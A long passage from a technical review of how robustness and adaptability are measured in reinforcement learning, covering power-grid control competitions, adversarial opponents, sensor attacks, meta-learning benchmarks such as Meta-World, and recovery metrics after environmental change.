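Omnes and colleagues also compared agents from the two 2020 competitions by running each agent on both the WCCI competition, which had no opponent, and the NeurIPS robustness track, which had one. They describe the opponent as the only major difference between the two.

| Agent | Developed for | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Drop |
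|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| reco_powerline (baseline) | – | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |

Zenghsh3, whose developers had no opponent to train against, lost two thirds of its score when it faced one, while Rl_agent lost a seventh. Lujixiang had the best score without an opponent but came third with one. Omnes and colleagues had expected the agent to drop, because even without an opponent it had failed one scenario and owed its high score to low energy losses.

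These results suggest that training against an opponent makes agents more robust, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent from the competition without an opponent. The three NeurIPS agents also beat zenghsh3 when there was no opponent, so they may be better agents overall. A proper test would be to train the same agent with and without an opponent.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind, with five training runs for each version. Training rewards were lower with an opponent, as expected in a harder environment, but varied much less between runs. The paper interprets this as a sign of more robust policies. However, the reward curves come from training scenarios, and similar results across runs mainly show that the training is repeatable, since it could also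 produce poor agents consistently.

### Preventing an overload or correcting it

An agent can survive the loss of a line by preparing the grid beforehand so that the loss causes no overload, which is preventive robustness. It can also relieve an overload before the simulator disconnects more lines, which is corrective robustness. The competition score rewards both because it depends only on whether the grid keeps running. The N-1 reward measures only prevention because the calculation ends before the agent can respond.

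This may explain why agents with high competition scores did not always earn a high N-1 reward. Omnes and colleagues measured the N-1 reward over the 24 test weeks with the opponent switched off. Rl_agent had the highest reward in almost every week, and losing any one of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agent than under reco_powerline, a simple baseline that reconnects lines. But binbinchen and lujixiang did little or no better than this baseline, although they had scored 52 and 45 against its 11 in the test with an opponent. Omnes and colleagues believe that these two agents relied on correcting overloads. This is plausible, but they left measuring corrective robustness to future work.

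Adding prevention to an agent can raise its score. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) improved the rule-based version of the binbinchen agent by considering N-1 security when choosing actions and by returning the grid to its original layout. Over 30 random seeds, performance rose by 27%, and the rule-based agent did about as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning. The 27% combines the effects of both changes, so it is unclear how much came from the preventive one, N-1 security.

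A simpler sign of preparation is how close the lines are to their limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports the peak load on any line alongside survival, to distinguish agents that "merely survive" from those that keep a safe margin. On a small grid without disturbances, an agent with a safety check that could veto its actions had an average peak of 89% of the limit and lasted 188 steps. Without the check, the figures were 92% and 164 steps. Peak load is easy to measure, but a grid can have plenty of spare capacity on every line and still fail if it loses a particular one.

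### Opponents that learn

In theory, an agent that withstands the most damaging permitted opponent will withstand all the others. The competition's opponent followed a fixed rule and was probably not the most damaging. Omnes and colleagues did not train an opponent because that would have required reliable and varied agents to train it against.

The competitions themselves produced such agents. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained opponents whose reward was the negative of the agent's. An opponent could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss would have caused an immediate blackout. These are the results for the winner of the NeurIPS robustness track, averaged over ten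 scenarios of up to three days:

| Opponent | Reward (thousands) | Time until blackout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 772.9 | no blackout in three days |
| Cuts lines at random | 94.7 | 9 hours |
| Cuts lines at random, favouring heavily loaded ones | 139.9 | 13 hours |
| Learned | 6.0 | 35 minutes |

The learned opponent reduced the agent's reward by 99%. A learned opponent also lowered the WCCI competition winner's score from 41.2 to −80.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. Overall, Pan and colleagues report that the winning agents' performance dropped by over 90%.

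Cutting lines at random reduced the NeurIPS winner's reward by 88%, so most of the damage did not require a clever opponent. This agent had won a competition against an opponent that also favoured heavily loaded lines but attacked only once a day. Most likely, the agent could handle one outage a day but not one every four hours, although Pan and colleagues did not test different frequencies.

An opponent can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Without one, the WCCI winner scored 47.9 and the third-placed agent 2.7. Against an opponent trained on the winner, they scored −81.7 and −64.9. One might suspect that this opponent had simply learned the winner's particular weaknesses. But the winner also did worse against an opponent trained on a weak baseline agent, with −23.1 against −6.8. (It did survive slightly longer in that test, so even this ranking depends on the score.)

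Pan and colleagues then gave the WCCI winner further training against different opponents, which is closer to the controlled comparison that Omnes and colleagues lacked:

| Further training | Score with no opponent | Score against a learned opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −76.5 |
| Against a random opponent | 42.2 | −85.7 |
| Against a learned opponent | 56.3 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned opponent helped in both tests, but training against the random one gave no protection against the learned one. Even the best version scored poorly under attack, though it lasted 333 steps instead of 46.

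A learned opponent finds a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one. The agent's worst-case return is therefore no higher than its return against that opponent, and it might be lower. Even an agent that withstands one opponent might fail against a better one.

### Is the worst case realistic?

A worst-case test is useless if no agent can survive the opponent, and a designer can always invent such an opponent. All agents would score the same, for example, against an opponent that could cut every line at once. Omnes and colleagues limited their opponent because they thought one that could cut a line at every step would be too unrealistic and would probably make the problem impossible to solve.

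*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the main challenge as building an uncertainty set that keeps the problem solvable without making the solution too conservative. On a power grid, an overly conservative agent might pay for expensive redispatching all week to guard against a failure that almost never happens.

Researchers disagree about which disturbances are too unrealistic. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the opponent can attack any heavily loaded line on the grid at every step, to represent something like a developing natural disaster. This test and one that removes one of ten known lines once a day both measure robustness to line outages, but their disturbances are very different.

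There is a good case for including learned opponents, because a deliberate attacker would look for weak points instead of choosing lines at random. Pan and colleagues also found that opponents trained against one agent did serious damage to other agents, which suggests that the opponents had found lines that are critical to the grid. Their opponents also worked within limits that are not absurd. But a worst-case result should be reported with what the opponent was allowed to do, because it can't be interpreted otherwise.

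An opponent's rules can also make a test too easy. In the AI4RealNet challenge, a 2026 successor to the earlier competitions, the opponent cancels an attack if any of the lines it could attack in that region is already out of service. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* exploits this by keeping one line in each region disconnected when the grid can spare it. It completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test. The paper discloses this tactic, which the rules allow. But a storm can still knock out a line when another is already disconnected, so part of the result may not carry over to real outages.

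### Disturbing the agent's measurements

The opponents so far all change the grid itself, but a disturbance can also change only what the agent observes, as a broken sensor or a hacker might. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an existing agent this way on a 14-substation grid. They were motivated partly by the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not give detailed methods for measuring robustness.

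They used three kinds of disturbance:

- **Random faults** imitate missing or wrong measurements, which last half an hour on average.
- **Calculated changes** alter measurements by up to 10% at every step, in a way meant to make the agent's preferred action look worse.
- **Learned attacks** come from a program that has learned when to interfere and with which measurements.

Over 35 episodes of up to four weeks, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time under random faults and calculated changes, except in the test with a new random fault at every step. Under learned attacks, it kept less than 30% of both. As in Pan and colleagues' study, testing only random disturbances would have made the agent look much safer than it was.

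Tjhay and colleagues also counted how often a disturbance changed the agent's decision. Calculated changes altered the decision fewer than 2 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for learned attacks. This count can reveal a problem before it causes a blackout. An agent under random faults kept most of its reward but took many more actions to get it, and unnecessary actions can cost money on a real grid.

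The most harmful disturbance can depend on the score used. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, a 2026 paper, compares two ways of falsifying voltage measurements. One lowered the agent's average reward more, while the other caused substantially more violations of the voltage limits, which would probably matter more to a grid operator.

### How quickly does performance recover?

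Two agents can lose the same amount of reward in different ways. One may have a deep drop that lasts an hour, and the other a shallow drop that lasts all week. Tjhay and colleagues therefore measure resilience separately from robustness. They compare the agent's reward with and without the disturbance and record three things:

- **Degradation time** runs from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward.
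- **Restorative time** runs from the lowest reward to the highest reward that follows.
- **The area between the two reward curves** combines the depth and the length of the loss.

In one example, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and then rose for about 110 (9 hours). The agent's policy did not change during this time, and its ordinary actions brought the grid back to a better state. The highest reward after the low point may still be below the normal level, so a short restorative time does not guarantee a full recovery.

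These measures need to be read together with survival. Learned attacks were by far the most destructive, but they caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, and those drops were the shallowest on average. This is probably because many failures ended in a blackout, which leaves no recovery to measure. Tjhay and colleagues also tracked how closely the grid's state matched its state in an undisturbed run. By that measure, recovery from learned attacks took 1,057 steps on average, more than twice as long as for any other disturbance.

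Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to robots and other agents that act in a physical environment. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes scores for "rebound" and "stability", calculated from an agent's recorded progress at several levels of stress.

### Benchmarks with many kinds of disturbance

An agent that copes with lost power lines may still fail when its sensors are faulty. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods across many disturbances, with over 60 tasks, most of them in robotics. It can disturb what the agent observes (including its reward), the actions it takes, or the environment. The disturbances can be random noise, deliberate attacks, changes to the robot (such as a longer torso), or changes to its surroundings (such as wind).

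Gu and colleagues distinguish tests in which the disturbance is also present in training from those in which it appears only afterwards. In their experiments with a simulated running robot, performance fell quickly as noise increased, and fell more when the agent had not trained with noise. They also used a large language model to falsify the observations of an agent trained with PPO. These attacks did more damage than random noise of the same size, and were more damaging every 100 steps than every 500.

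Their definition of robustness is broader than the power-grid competition's. It includes changes such as giving a robot a longer torso. The competition would have put this kind of change in its adaptability track because it creates a new context, much as a new energy mix does for a grid.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, published the largest comparison in October 2026. It covers 17 robust methods and six standard ones, with 273 different settings for the disturbances. These have six sources:

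| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Gravity is stronger, or a motor is weaker |
| Observation | A sensor is noisy |
| Action | The robot does not move exactly as commanded |
| Reward or cost | The feedback during training is wrong |
| Latency | Commands arrive late |
| Semantics | The goal has moved, or the camera image is blurred |

The main comparison used 20 of the methods and 220 settings, divided into four levels of severity. For the simulated walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. Scores run from roughly 0 for a random policy to 100 for a strong one. Both robust and standard methods did worse as the disturbances grew. Robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level, and their lead was smallest at the most severe level, at 5.1 points.

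Some of this lead may have little to do with robustness. Methods that learn from simulated futures scored 9.8 points above the average standard method but only 2.5 points above the standard algorithm they were built on (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9), so much of their advantage came from starting with a good algorithm. Another method, DR-SAC, varies gravity by up to 10% when training the walking robots. The mildest test level uses the same limits, so DR-SAC had already trained under similar conditions.

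The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict its strengths. Among methods that learn by interacting with an environment, DR-SAC, which was designed for changes in dynamics, had the best results for both dynamics and latency. ATLA-SA-PPO, designed for false observations, was also the best of these methods at handling disturbed actions. It may have benefited from training for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. When several disturbances occurred together, ATLA-SA-PPO and the strongest method that learns from fixed data both fell below half their normal scores.

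Chen and colleagues define robust reinforcement learning with the same max-min formula as Grand-Clément, but their main scores are averages over many settings, so a method can rank highly and still fail badly in one of them. Averages can also hide unsafe behaviour. In a test where a robot arm had to open a drawer, two methods each succeeded 99.6% of the time, but one kept the strain on the robot's joints within the permitted budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

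## How is the ability to adapt measured?

Researchers call agents adaptable for at least three reasons. A heating controller in an unfamiliar house, for example, may follow one fixed rule that works well enough in every kind of house it trained for. The power-grid competition's adaptability track required only this kind of adaptability for its new energy mixes. The controller may instead infer from the first evening's temperatures that the house loses heat quickly, and start heating earlier for the rest of the episode. Or it may do badly in the first few test episodes and improve from one to the next.

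Using experience from the test environment can improve results even within a single episode. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded movements in varying wind and gravity. A policy that could not identify the current conditions had to use actions that worked acceptably on average. Giving the policy an additional input, an estimate of the conditions based on its recent history, reduced the error in the robot's joint positions by 8% within the training range and by 4% outside it.

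A test of adaptation must specify what information the agent receives, how much experience it gets in the test environment, whether its weights may change there, and whether early failures count. On the amount of experience, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes few-shot learning, in which the agent must learn a task within a handful of episodes, from many-shot learning, which takes longer.

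### The meta-learning protocol

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it becomes quick at learning new ones. A widely used benchmark for it is Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it somewhere else. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe how the test works:

1. The designers divide the tasks. The ML10 split has 10 training tasks and 5 test tasks, and the ML45 split has 45 training tasks and 5 test tasks.
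2. The agent trains on the training tasks. The positions of goals and objects vary, so it cannot succeed by memorising one set of movements.
3. In the test, the agent faces a new task with a particular goal position. It has 10 episodes to adapt.
4. It then attempts the same task three more times, and only these attempts count.
5. The testers repeat this for every goal position in all five test tasks and average the success rates.

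The benchmark hides the goal position from the agent by replacing its coordinates with zeros. In a pushing task, for example, the agent must work out from its rewards where the object should go. The rewards come at every step and rise as the arm makes progress, so the agent gets far more guidance than a robot that is told only at the end whether it succeeded.

Meta-World allows both standard methods, which use the ten free episodes differently. MAML learns initial weights, then changes them in each test task by gradient updates. RL², which Packer and colleagues also tested, keeps its weights fixed and relies on its memory of earlier episodes.

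### Why many Meta-World results were not comparable

At some point after the benchmark's release, a new set of reward functions replaced the old one without clear documentation. The scales are very different. In the task of picking up and placing an object, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one stops at 10. Researchers went on comparing results from both versions. McLean and colleagues reran three methods from one such comparison on MT10, which tests agents on the same ten tasks they trained on. These are the success rates in percent:

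| Method | Earlier published comparison | Rerun with old rewards | Rerun with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization scored slightly higher than MOORE when both used the new rewards. The earlier comparison had shown MOORE 17 points ahead, but MOORE had used the new rewards and Soft Modularization the old ones.

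MT10 does not test adaptation, but the change of rewards also affected the benchmarks that do, ML10 and ML45. RL² did much worse on both with the old rewards. McLean and colleagues think this is because its network takes the raw rewards as an input, and such large numbers make it hard to train. MAML did about equally well with either version. With the new rewards, the two methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and neither did particularly well. More training tasks did not help MAML, which performed about the same on ML10, ML45 and a new set with 25 training tasks. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) found that MAML had success rates of 21.0% on the ML10 training tasks and 13.2% on the test tasks.

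*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, October 2026) reports success rates above 50% on the test tasks of ML10 and ML45. These figures are not comparable with those for MAML, because METTA's agent could see the goal's coordinates, which Meta-World+ hides. Still, the improvement seems real, since METTA beat other methods by up to about 40 points under the same rules.

Najar and colleagues also tested how much a visible goal matters. METTA contains a small memory network whose weights are reset each episode and change at every step, while its other weights stay fixed during the test. When they switched off these changes, METTA did about as well as before on ML10 with visible goals, where it mainly had to recognise the kind of task. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, switching off the changes greatly lowered the success rate in the first episode, and the agent had still not caught up by episode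 25. ML10 with visible goals therefore tests generalisation to new kinds of task, but it barely tests METTA's ability to learn during an episode.

A strict ban on changing weights during the test would exclude METTA but allow RL², even though METTA's weight changes serve the same purpose as RL²'s memory. A clearer rule would specify what the agent may store and when the testers erase it.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

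The best-known test of adaptation over repeated attempts comes from DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023). In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the team trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close to each other. An agent that needs the purple cube has to discover this by experimenting.

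AdA attempts the same task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA's memory does not, and its weights stay fixed throughout the test. AdA had between one and six attempts per task in training, and the test also included numbers of attempts that it had never had before. It receives a description of the goal and information about the current attempt and the time. (The paper calls each attempt a trial and the whole series an episode. Many other papers, including *METTA*, use the two words the other way round.)

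When given a task it had not trained on, AdA explored, then found a solution and refined it. It adapted on about the same timescale as trained human players. Networks whose memory let them look back at specific earlier moments adapted in these worlds, but an ordinary recurrent network could not.

Few groups could repeat a project like this, because a team of developers had to adapt a commercial game engine to generate the tasks. Grigsby and colleagues argue that simulated environments are becoming cheap, but that it is still hard to write reward functions for everything an agent might have to do. Their 2026 method, MetaBFM, therefore combines training on known rewards with practice without task rewards. It matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the kinds of objectives it had trained on, and could also adapt to others.

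Najar and colleagues directly measured how agents use earlier experience, which a rising score over repeated attempts does not show. In a maze where the only reward was at the goal, they recorded how much of the maze each agent visited and how far its routes in consecutive episodes overlapped. An overlap of 1 means the agent visited exactly the same places. TrMRL, a transformer-based agent, had an overlap of 1.000, so it kept searching where it had already been despite having access to its earlier experience. METTA, with an overlap of 0.792, took an average of 195 steps to reach the goal or run out of time, compared with 373 for TrMRL.

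### Whether the first episodes count

Grigsby and colleagues describe two ways of scoring repeated attempts. If R_i is the return in test episode i, the two scores are:

Total(k) = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k

After practice(k) = R_(k+1)

The total includes every failure along the way. The score after practice gives the agent k free episodes and counts only the next one. The choice can decide which agent wins, as in this invented example with a steady agent and one that learns during the test:

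| Test episode | Steady agent | Learning agent | Steady agent's total | Learning agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 180 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 240 | 150 |
| 5 | 60 | 90 | 300 | 240 |
| 6 | 60 | 90 | 360 | 330 |
| 7 | 60 | 90 | 420 | 420 |
| 8 | 60 | 90 | 480 | 510 |

The learning curves cross between episodes 3 and 4. On a zero-shot test, which uses only the first episode, the steady agent scores 60 and the learning agent 0. On a test with three unscored episodes first, the learning agent scores 80 and the steady agent 60. If every episode counts, the steady agent is ahead after six episodes, the two are level after seven, and the learning agent leads after eight. Meta-World's rule of ten unscored episodes followed by three scored ones would put the learning agent ahead without showing how badly it started.

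Which rule is better depends on the use. A factory can let a robot practise with a new part before production starts, so unscored episodes make sense there. A grid operator needs to count failures from the first episode, because each one could be a blackout. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply the rule that suits their situation.

The rule also affects how an agent should behave. An agent can experiment as much as it likes in episodes that don't count, but when every episode counts, an experiment is worthwhile only if it leads to enough extra reward later. Researchers call a policy Bayes-optimal if it best balances experimentation against immediate reward for a given distribution of tasks. An agent trained under one rule may therefore do poorly under the other, even if it is good at adapting.

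Even the whole curve can mislead if it has only one point per episode. A flat curve may mean that the agent does not adapt, or that it adapts so quickly that it already does well in the first episode. METTA did well from the first episode in a task where a simulated running robot had to find out its target speed. One way to tell whether such a result depends on adaptation is to switch off part of the agent's memory, as Najar and colleagues did in other tasks.

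### Measuring a change during operation

Conditions can also change while an agent is working. Its performance then typically drops and, if it adapts, recovers. Tjhay and colleagues measured the recovery times on the power grid using an agent whose policy stayed the same. When a change is permanent and the agent keeps learning, recovery depends on how well it learns the new conditions.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a set of measures for this case. They first convert performance to a scale from 0 to 1, and then record:

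- the immediate impact, which is the first result after the change minus the last one before it;
- the recovery time T_rec, which runs from the change until performance has passed its lowest point and reached a target level;
- the final performance Z_end, which is the last result in the period under study;
- the recovery gain Δ_rec, which is Z_end minus the lowest result after the change.

The recovery time is 0 if performance never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the target. If the agent needs to recover but does not reach the target, the recovery time is the length of the whole period after the change, H_post.

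The shift adaptation score (SAS) combines these measures, except for the immediate impact, with the average performance before the change, Z_pre, and after it, Z_post:

Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (1 + (1 − Z_post))] × (Z_post − Z_pre)

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post) × (1 − Δ_rec) × (1 − Z_end)]

Despite its name, Z_final is the average performance after the change, moved part of the way towards the average before the change. The numerator of the SAS combines Z_final with performance at the end, and the denominator lowers the score for slow recovery.

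Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes before a change and averages 60% over the 150 episodes after it. Its success rate falls to 40% at its lowest and ends at 80%, without reaching a target of 90%. Then Z_final = 0.6 + (0.4 / 1.4) × 0.3 = 0.686, and the numerator is √(0.686 × 0.8) = 0.741. T_rec / H_post is 1 because the agent did not reach the target. The recovery gain is 0.4, so the denominator is 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.12, and the SAS is 0.66.

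Oddly, a deeper fall after the change can raise an agent's SAS, because it makes the recovery gain larger. If the same agent had fallen to 20% instead of 40%, with the same average and final performance, its score would rise to 0.69. The SAS also partly rewards an agent for having performed well before the change, which is not the same as adapting to it. If the agent had succeeded in only 60% of episodes before the change and then behaved exactly as in the original example, its score would drop to 0.62.

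### The Gridworld results

Wibowo and colleagues tried the score on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, where an agent has to reach a target and sees only the cells around it. They compared three standard learning algorithms: DQN, A2C and PPO. Each agent learned for 400 episodes, and one part of the setup changed after episode 250. The table gives the average SAS over five runs:

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
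|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| The obstacles began to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| The agent started from another side of the grid | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| The agent rounded the values it used to choose actions | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| The rewards had a different scale | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

When the obstacles began to move, DQN did best and PPO worst, but the order was reversed when the view shifted. If only one of these changes had been tested, either DQN or PPO would have seemed the most adaptable, depending on the change. Wibowo and colleagues caution that results varied widely between runs and that several of the differences are small by comparison.

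Some of the figures are hard to interpret because each point on the curves is the success rate over the previous 50 episodes, so a single new episode can move it by at most 0.02. The immediate impact of every change therefore looks tiny, between −0.020 and 0.004. But DQN's −0.020 after the change of starting side is the largest drop this measure can show. It means that the agent failed the first episode after the change in all five runs.

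The smoothing also lengthens the measured recovery time. If an agent that had always succeeded fails ten times in a row after a change and then succeeds every time, its recovery time with the 90% target would be 55 episodes, because the failures stay in the average long after they stop.

The 90% target was the same for all three algorithms, although PPO had succeeded in only 73% of episodes just before the change. An agent whose success rate fell and then returned to 73% would count as unrecovered. PPO was also still improving when the rounding began. Its average success rate then rose from 73% to 81%, but it did better still in a run without any change, so the rounding did hold it back. Wibowo and colleagues included such runs for every algorithm. Without them, readers could easily mistake ordinary learning for adaptation.

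### NovGrid's separate measures

An older benchmark keeps its measures apart instead of combining them. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, change the rules of a small grid world partway through training. In their example, a door that used to open with one key suddenly needs a different one. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the agent does not know when the change will come and can discover it only through experience. Balloch and colleagues tested an agent trained with PPO, which had 500,000 steps to learn before the change and another 500,000 after it:

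| NovGrid measure | What it means | Result for PPO | Closest measure in Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Performance after the change without any adaptation, compared with a random agent | 0.05 | Immediate impact |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Performance after one episode in the changed environment | 0.22 | None |
| Adaptive efficiency | Steps until performance settles | About 300,000 | Recovery time |
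| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Settled performance, compared with a random agent | 0.8 | Final performance |

The random agent scored zero here. The four results show that the old policy was almost useless after the change, that one episode of experience helped a little, and that reaching a good policy took hundreds of thousands of steps. A single score would not have shown these differences. But adaptive efficiency can mislead on its own, since an agent that quickly settles on a poor policy looks efficient. The recovery time of Wibowo and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring a target level, although someone has to choose the target.

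Both sets of measures work best when a change makes the task harder. Balloch and colleagues also describe "shortcut" changes, such as a locked door that becomes unlocked. An agent that still fetches the key will succeed as often as before. If it always succeeds, its SAS based on success rate is 1, even though it has not adapted. NovGrid's comparison with a random agent might help reveal the missed shortcut, because an unlocked door helps the random agent too. A more direct test would be to train another agent from scratch in the changed environment, much as Taboga and colleagues trained specialists for individual houses, and measure how much faster it reaches the goal than the original agent.

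## Are robustness and adaptability separate abilities?

When Marot and colleagues called the competition's two problems "orthogonal", they were giving a practical reason for having two tracks. Separate problems were clearer for participants, who could enter whichever track suited them. But the two tests do not necessarily measure different abilities, because an agent might use the same skill to cope with a lost power line and with a new energy mix.

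### Robust and adaptive control

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, supports the view that robustness and adaptability are different. A robust controller follows one fixed rule that works acceptably for a set of possible systems. An adaptive controller estimates the properties of its system while running and adjusts its behaviour to them. The heating controller with one fixed rule for every house is robust in this sense, and the one that works out how quickly its house loses heat is adaptive.

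Robust and adaptive controllers have different weaknesses. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robust policy trained for widely different conditions may act conservatively and lose precision, even on the standard robot. An adaptive controller needs evidence about the plant, and *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) notes that traditional adaptive methods assume a known type of plant and actions varied enough to reveal its properties. Both assumptions are hard to establish for learned policies.

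Reinforcement learning has a similar division. In domain randomisation, the agent trains in a simulator that randomly varies physical properties such as friction and weight. *Physical AI* contrasts policies that tolerate the whole range of conditions with policies that infer the current condition from recent history. The two approaches can also differ in when they need computing power. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) compares them on a legged robot with an uneven load. The robust policies train for 200 million simulated steps and receive no estimate of the load. The adaptive controller needs no policy training, but has to choose a model of the robot and plan its movements during operation.

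The line between the two is less clear than it looks, as an example from Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, shows. A controller has to bring a number x to zero, and x changes according to

x_{t+1} = a × x_t + u_t

where u_t is the controller's action and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, x grows by 10% in size at every step. Suppose the controller reacts only to the current state, with u_t = k × x_t. Then x shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. This requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 for the first plant, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for the second, so no k works for both.

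A controller that remembers one earlier state can handle both plants with the rule u_t = −0.21 × x_{t−1}. Over two steps without control, x grows by a factor of a² = 1.21 whether a is positive or negative, so pushing against the earlier state is right for both. This controller follows a fixed rule and never estimates a, which makes it robust in the traditional sense, but it depends on memory, as adaptive controllers do. Fujinami and colleagues point out that if a policy may use its history in any way, domain randomisation becomes similar to adaptive control. The best solution is then generally too hard to compute, and the two approaches differ mainly in what the policy may remember.

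### How limited training hides the context

A more direct challenge to the separation comes from Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They argue that an agent may need to adapt in unseen contexts even if it can observe everything around it. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent trains in a limited number of contexts. Many possible environments are consistent with what it experienced there, but differ elsewhere.
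2. In the test, the agent acts in one of these environments without knowing which.
3. The task is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning that part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment, which stays the same for the whole episode. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, because it results from gaps in the agent's knowledge.
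4. If the assumed probabilities of the possible environments are right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the test. The best policy for one is therefore the best for the other.
5. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the past, because earlier results contain evidence about the hidden part. The best zero-shot policy therefore generally has to adapt within the episode.

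In symbols, step 4 means that

J_test(π) = E[J(π, M)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

where D is the evidence from training and P(M | D) is the probability of environment M given that evidence.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, and looking through the windows works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

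Another test of the idea used pictures of clothing. The agent had to keep guessing what a picture showed until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN kept repeating the same wrong guess. A version that ruled out its earlier guesses did equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

Suppose that, given an agent's training, there is an 80% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat. An agent that guesses "shirt" first and then "coat" averages 0.2 wrong guesses. By Ghosh and colleagues' formula, the best policy without memory guesses at random, choosing "shirt" two thirds of the time, and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes the fifth of episodes in which the picture shows a coat.

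The argument does not show that every agent has to adapt, because if one policy is best in every possible environment, the agent can simply follow it. Being best in most of them is not enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with 99% probability can still do worse on average than random actions if it performs badly enough in the remaining 1% of cases.

Their results on larger tasks support only part of the argument. They trained four linked policies on different samples of video-game levels and combined them into one. On new levels, the combined policy beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. But it chose its actions from the current state alone, so the results show that taking uncertainty into account during training helps, but don't show whether adapting within an episode does.

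The argument applies to disturbances as well as new contexts, and it depends on whether the agent can observe the change directly. A power-grid agent can see that a line is disconnected, so it does not have to infer this from experience. But if a robot's motor loses some of its strength and no signal reports it, the robot has to notice that its movements no longer have the usual effect.

### When is it worth experimenting?

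Whether an agent should gather information depends on what it costs. Suppose an agent acts for H steps in one of two equally likely contexts, and sees its reward after each step:

| Action | Reward in context one | Reward in context two |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The safe action isn't the best in either context, but an agent without memory should always choose it, because any mixture of A and B averages only 0.5 per step.

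An agent with memory can try A and switch to B if it gets a zero. Its return is H in context one and H − 1 in context two, for an average of H − 0.5. Safe play earns 0.6H in both:

| Steps (H) | Safe play | Trying A, average | Trying A, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 9 |

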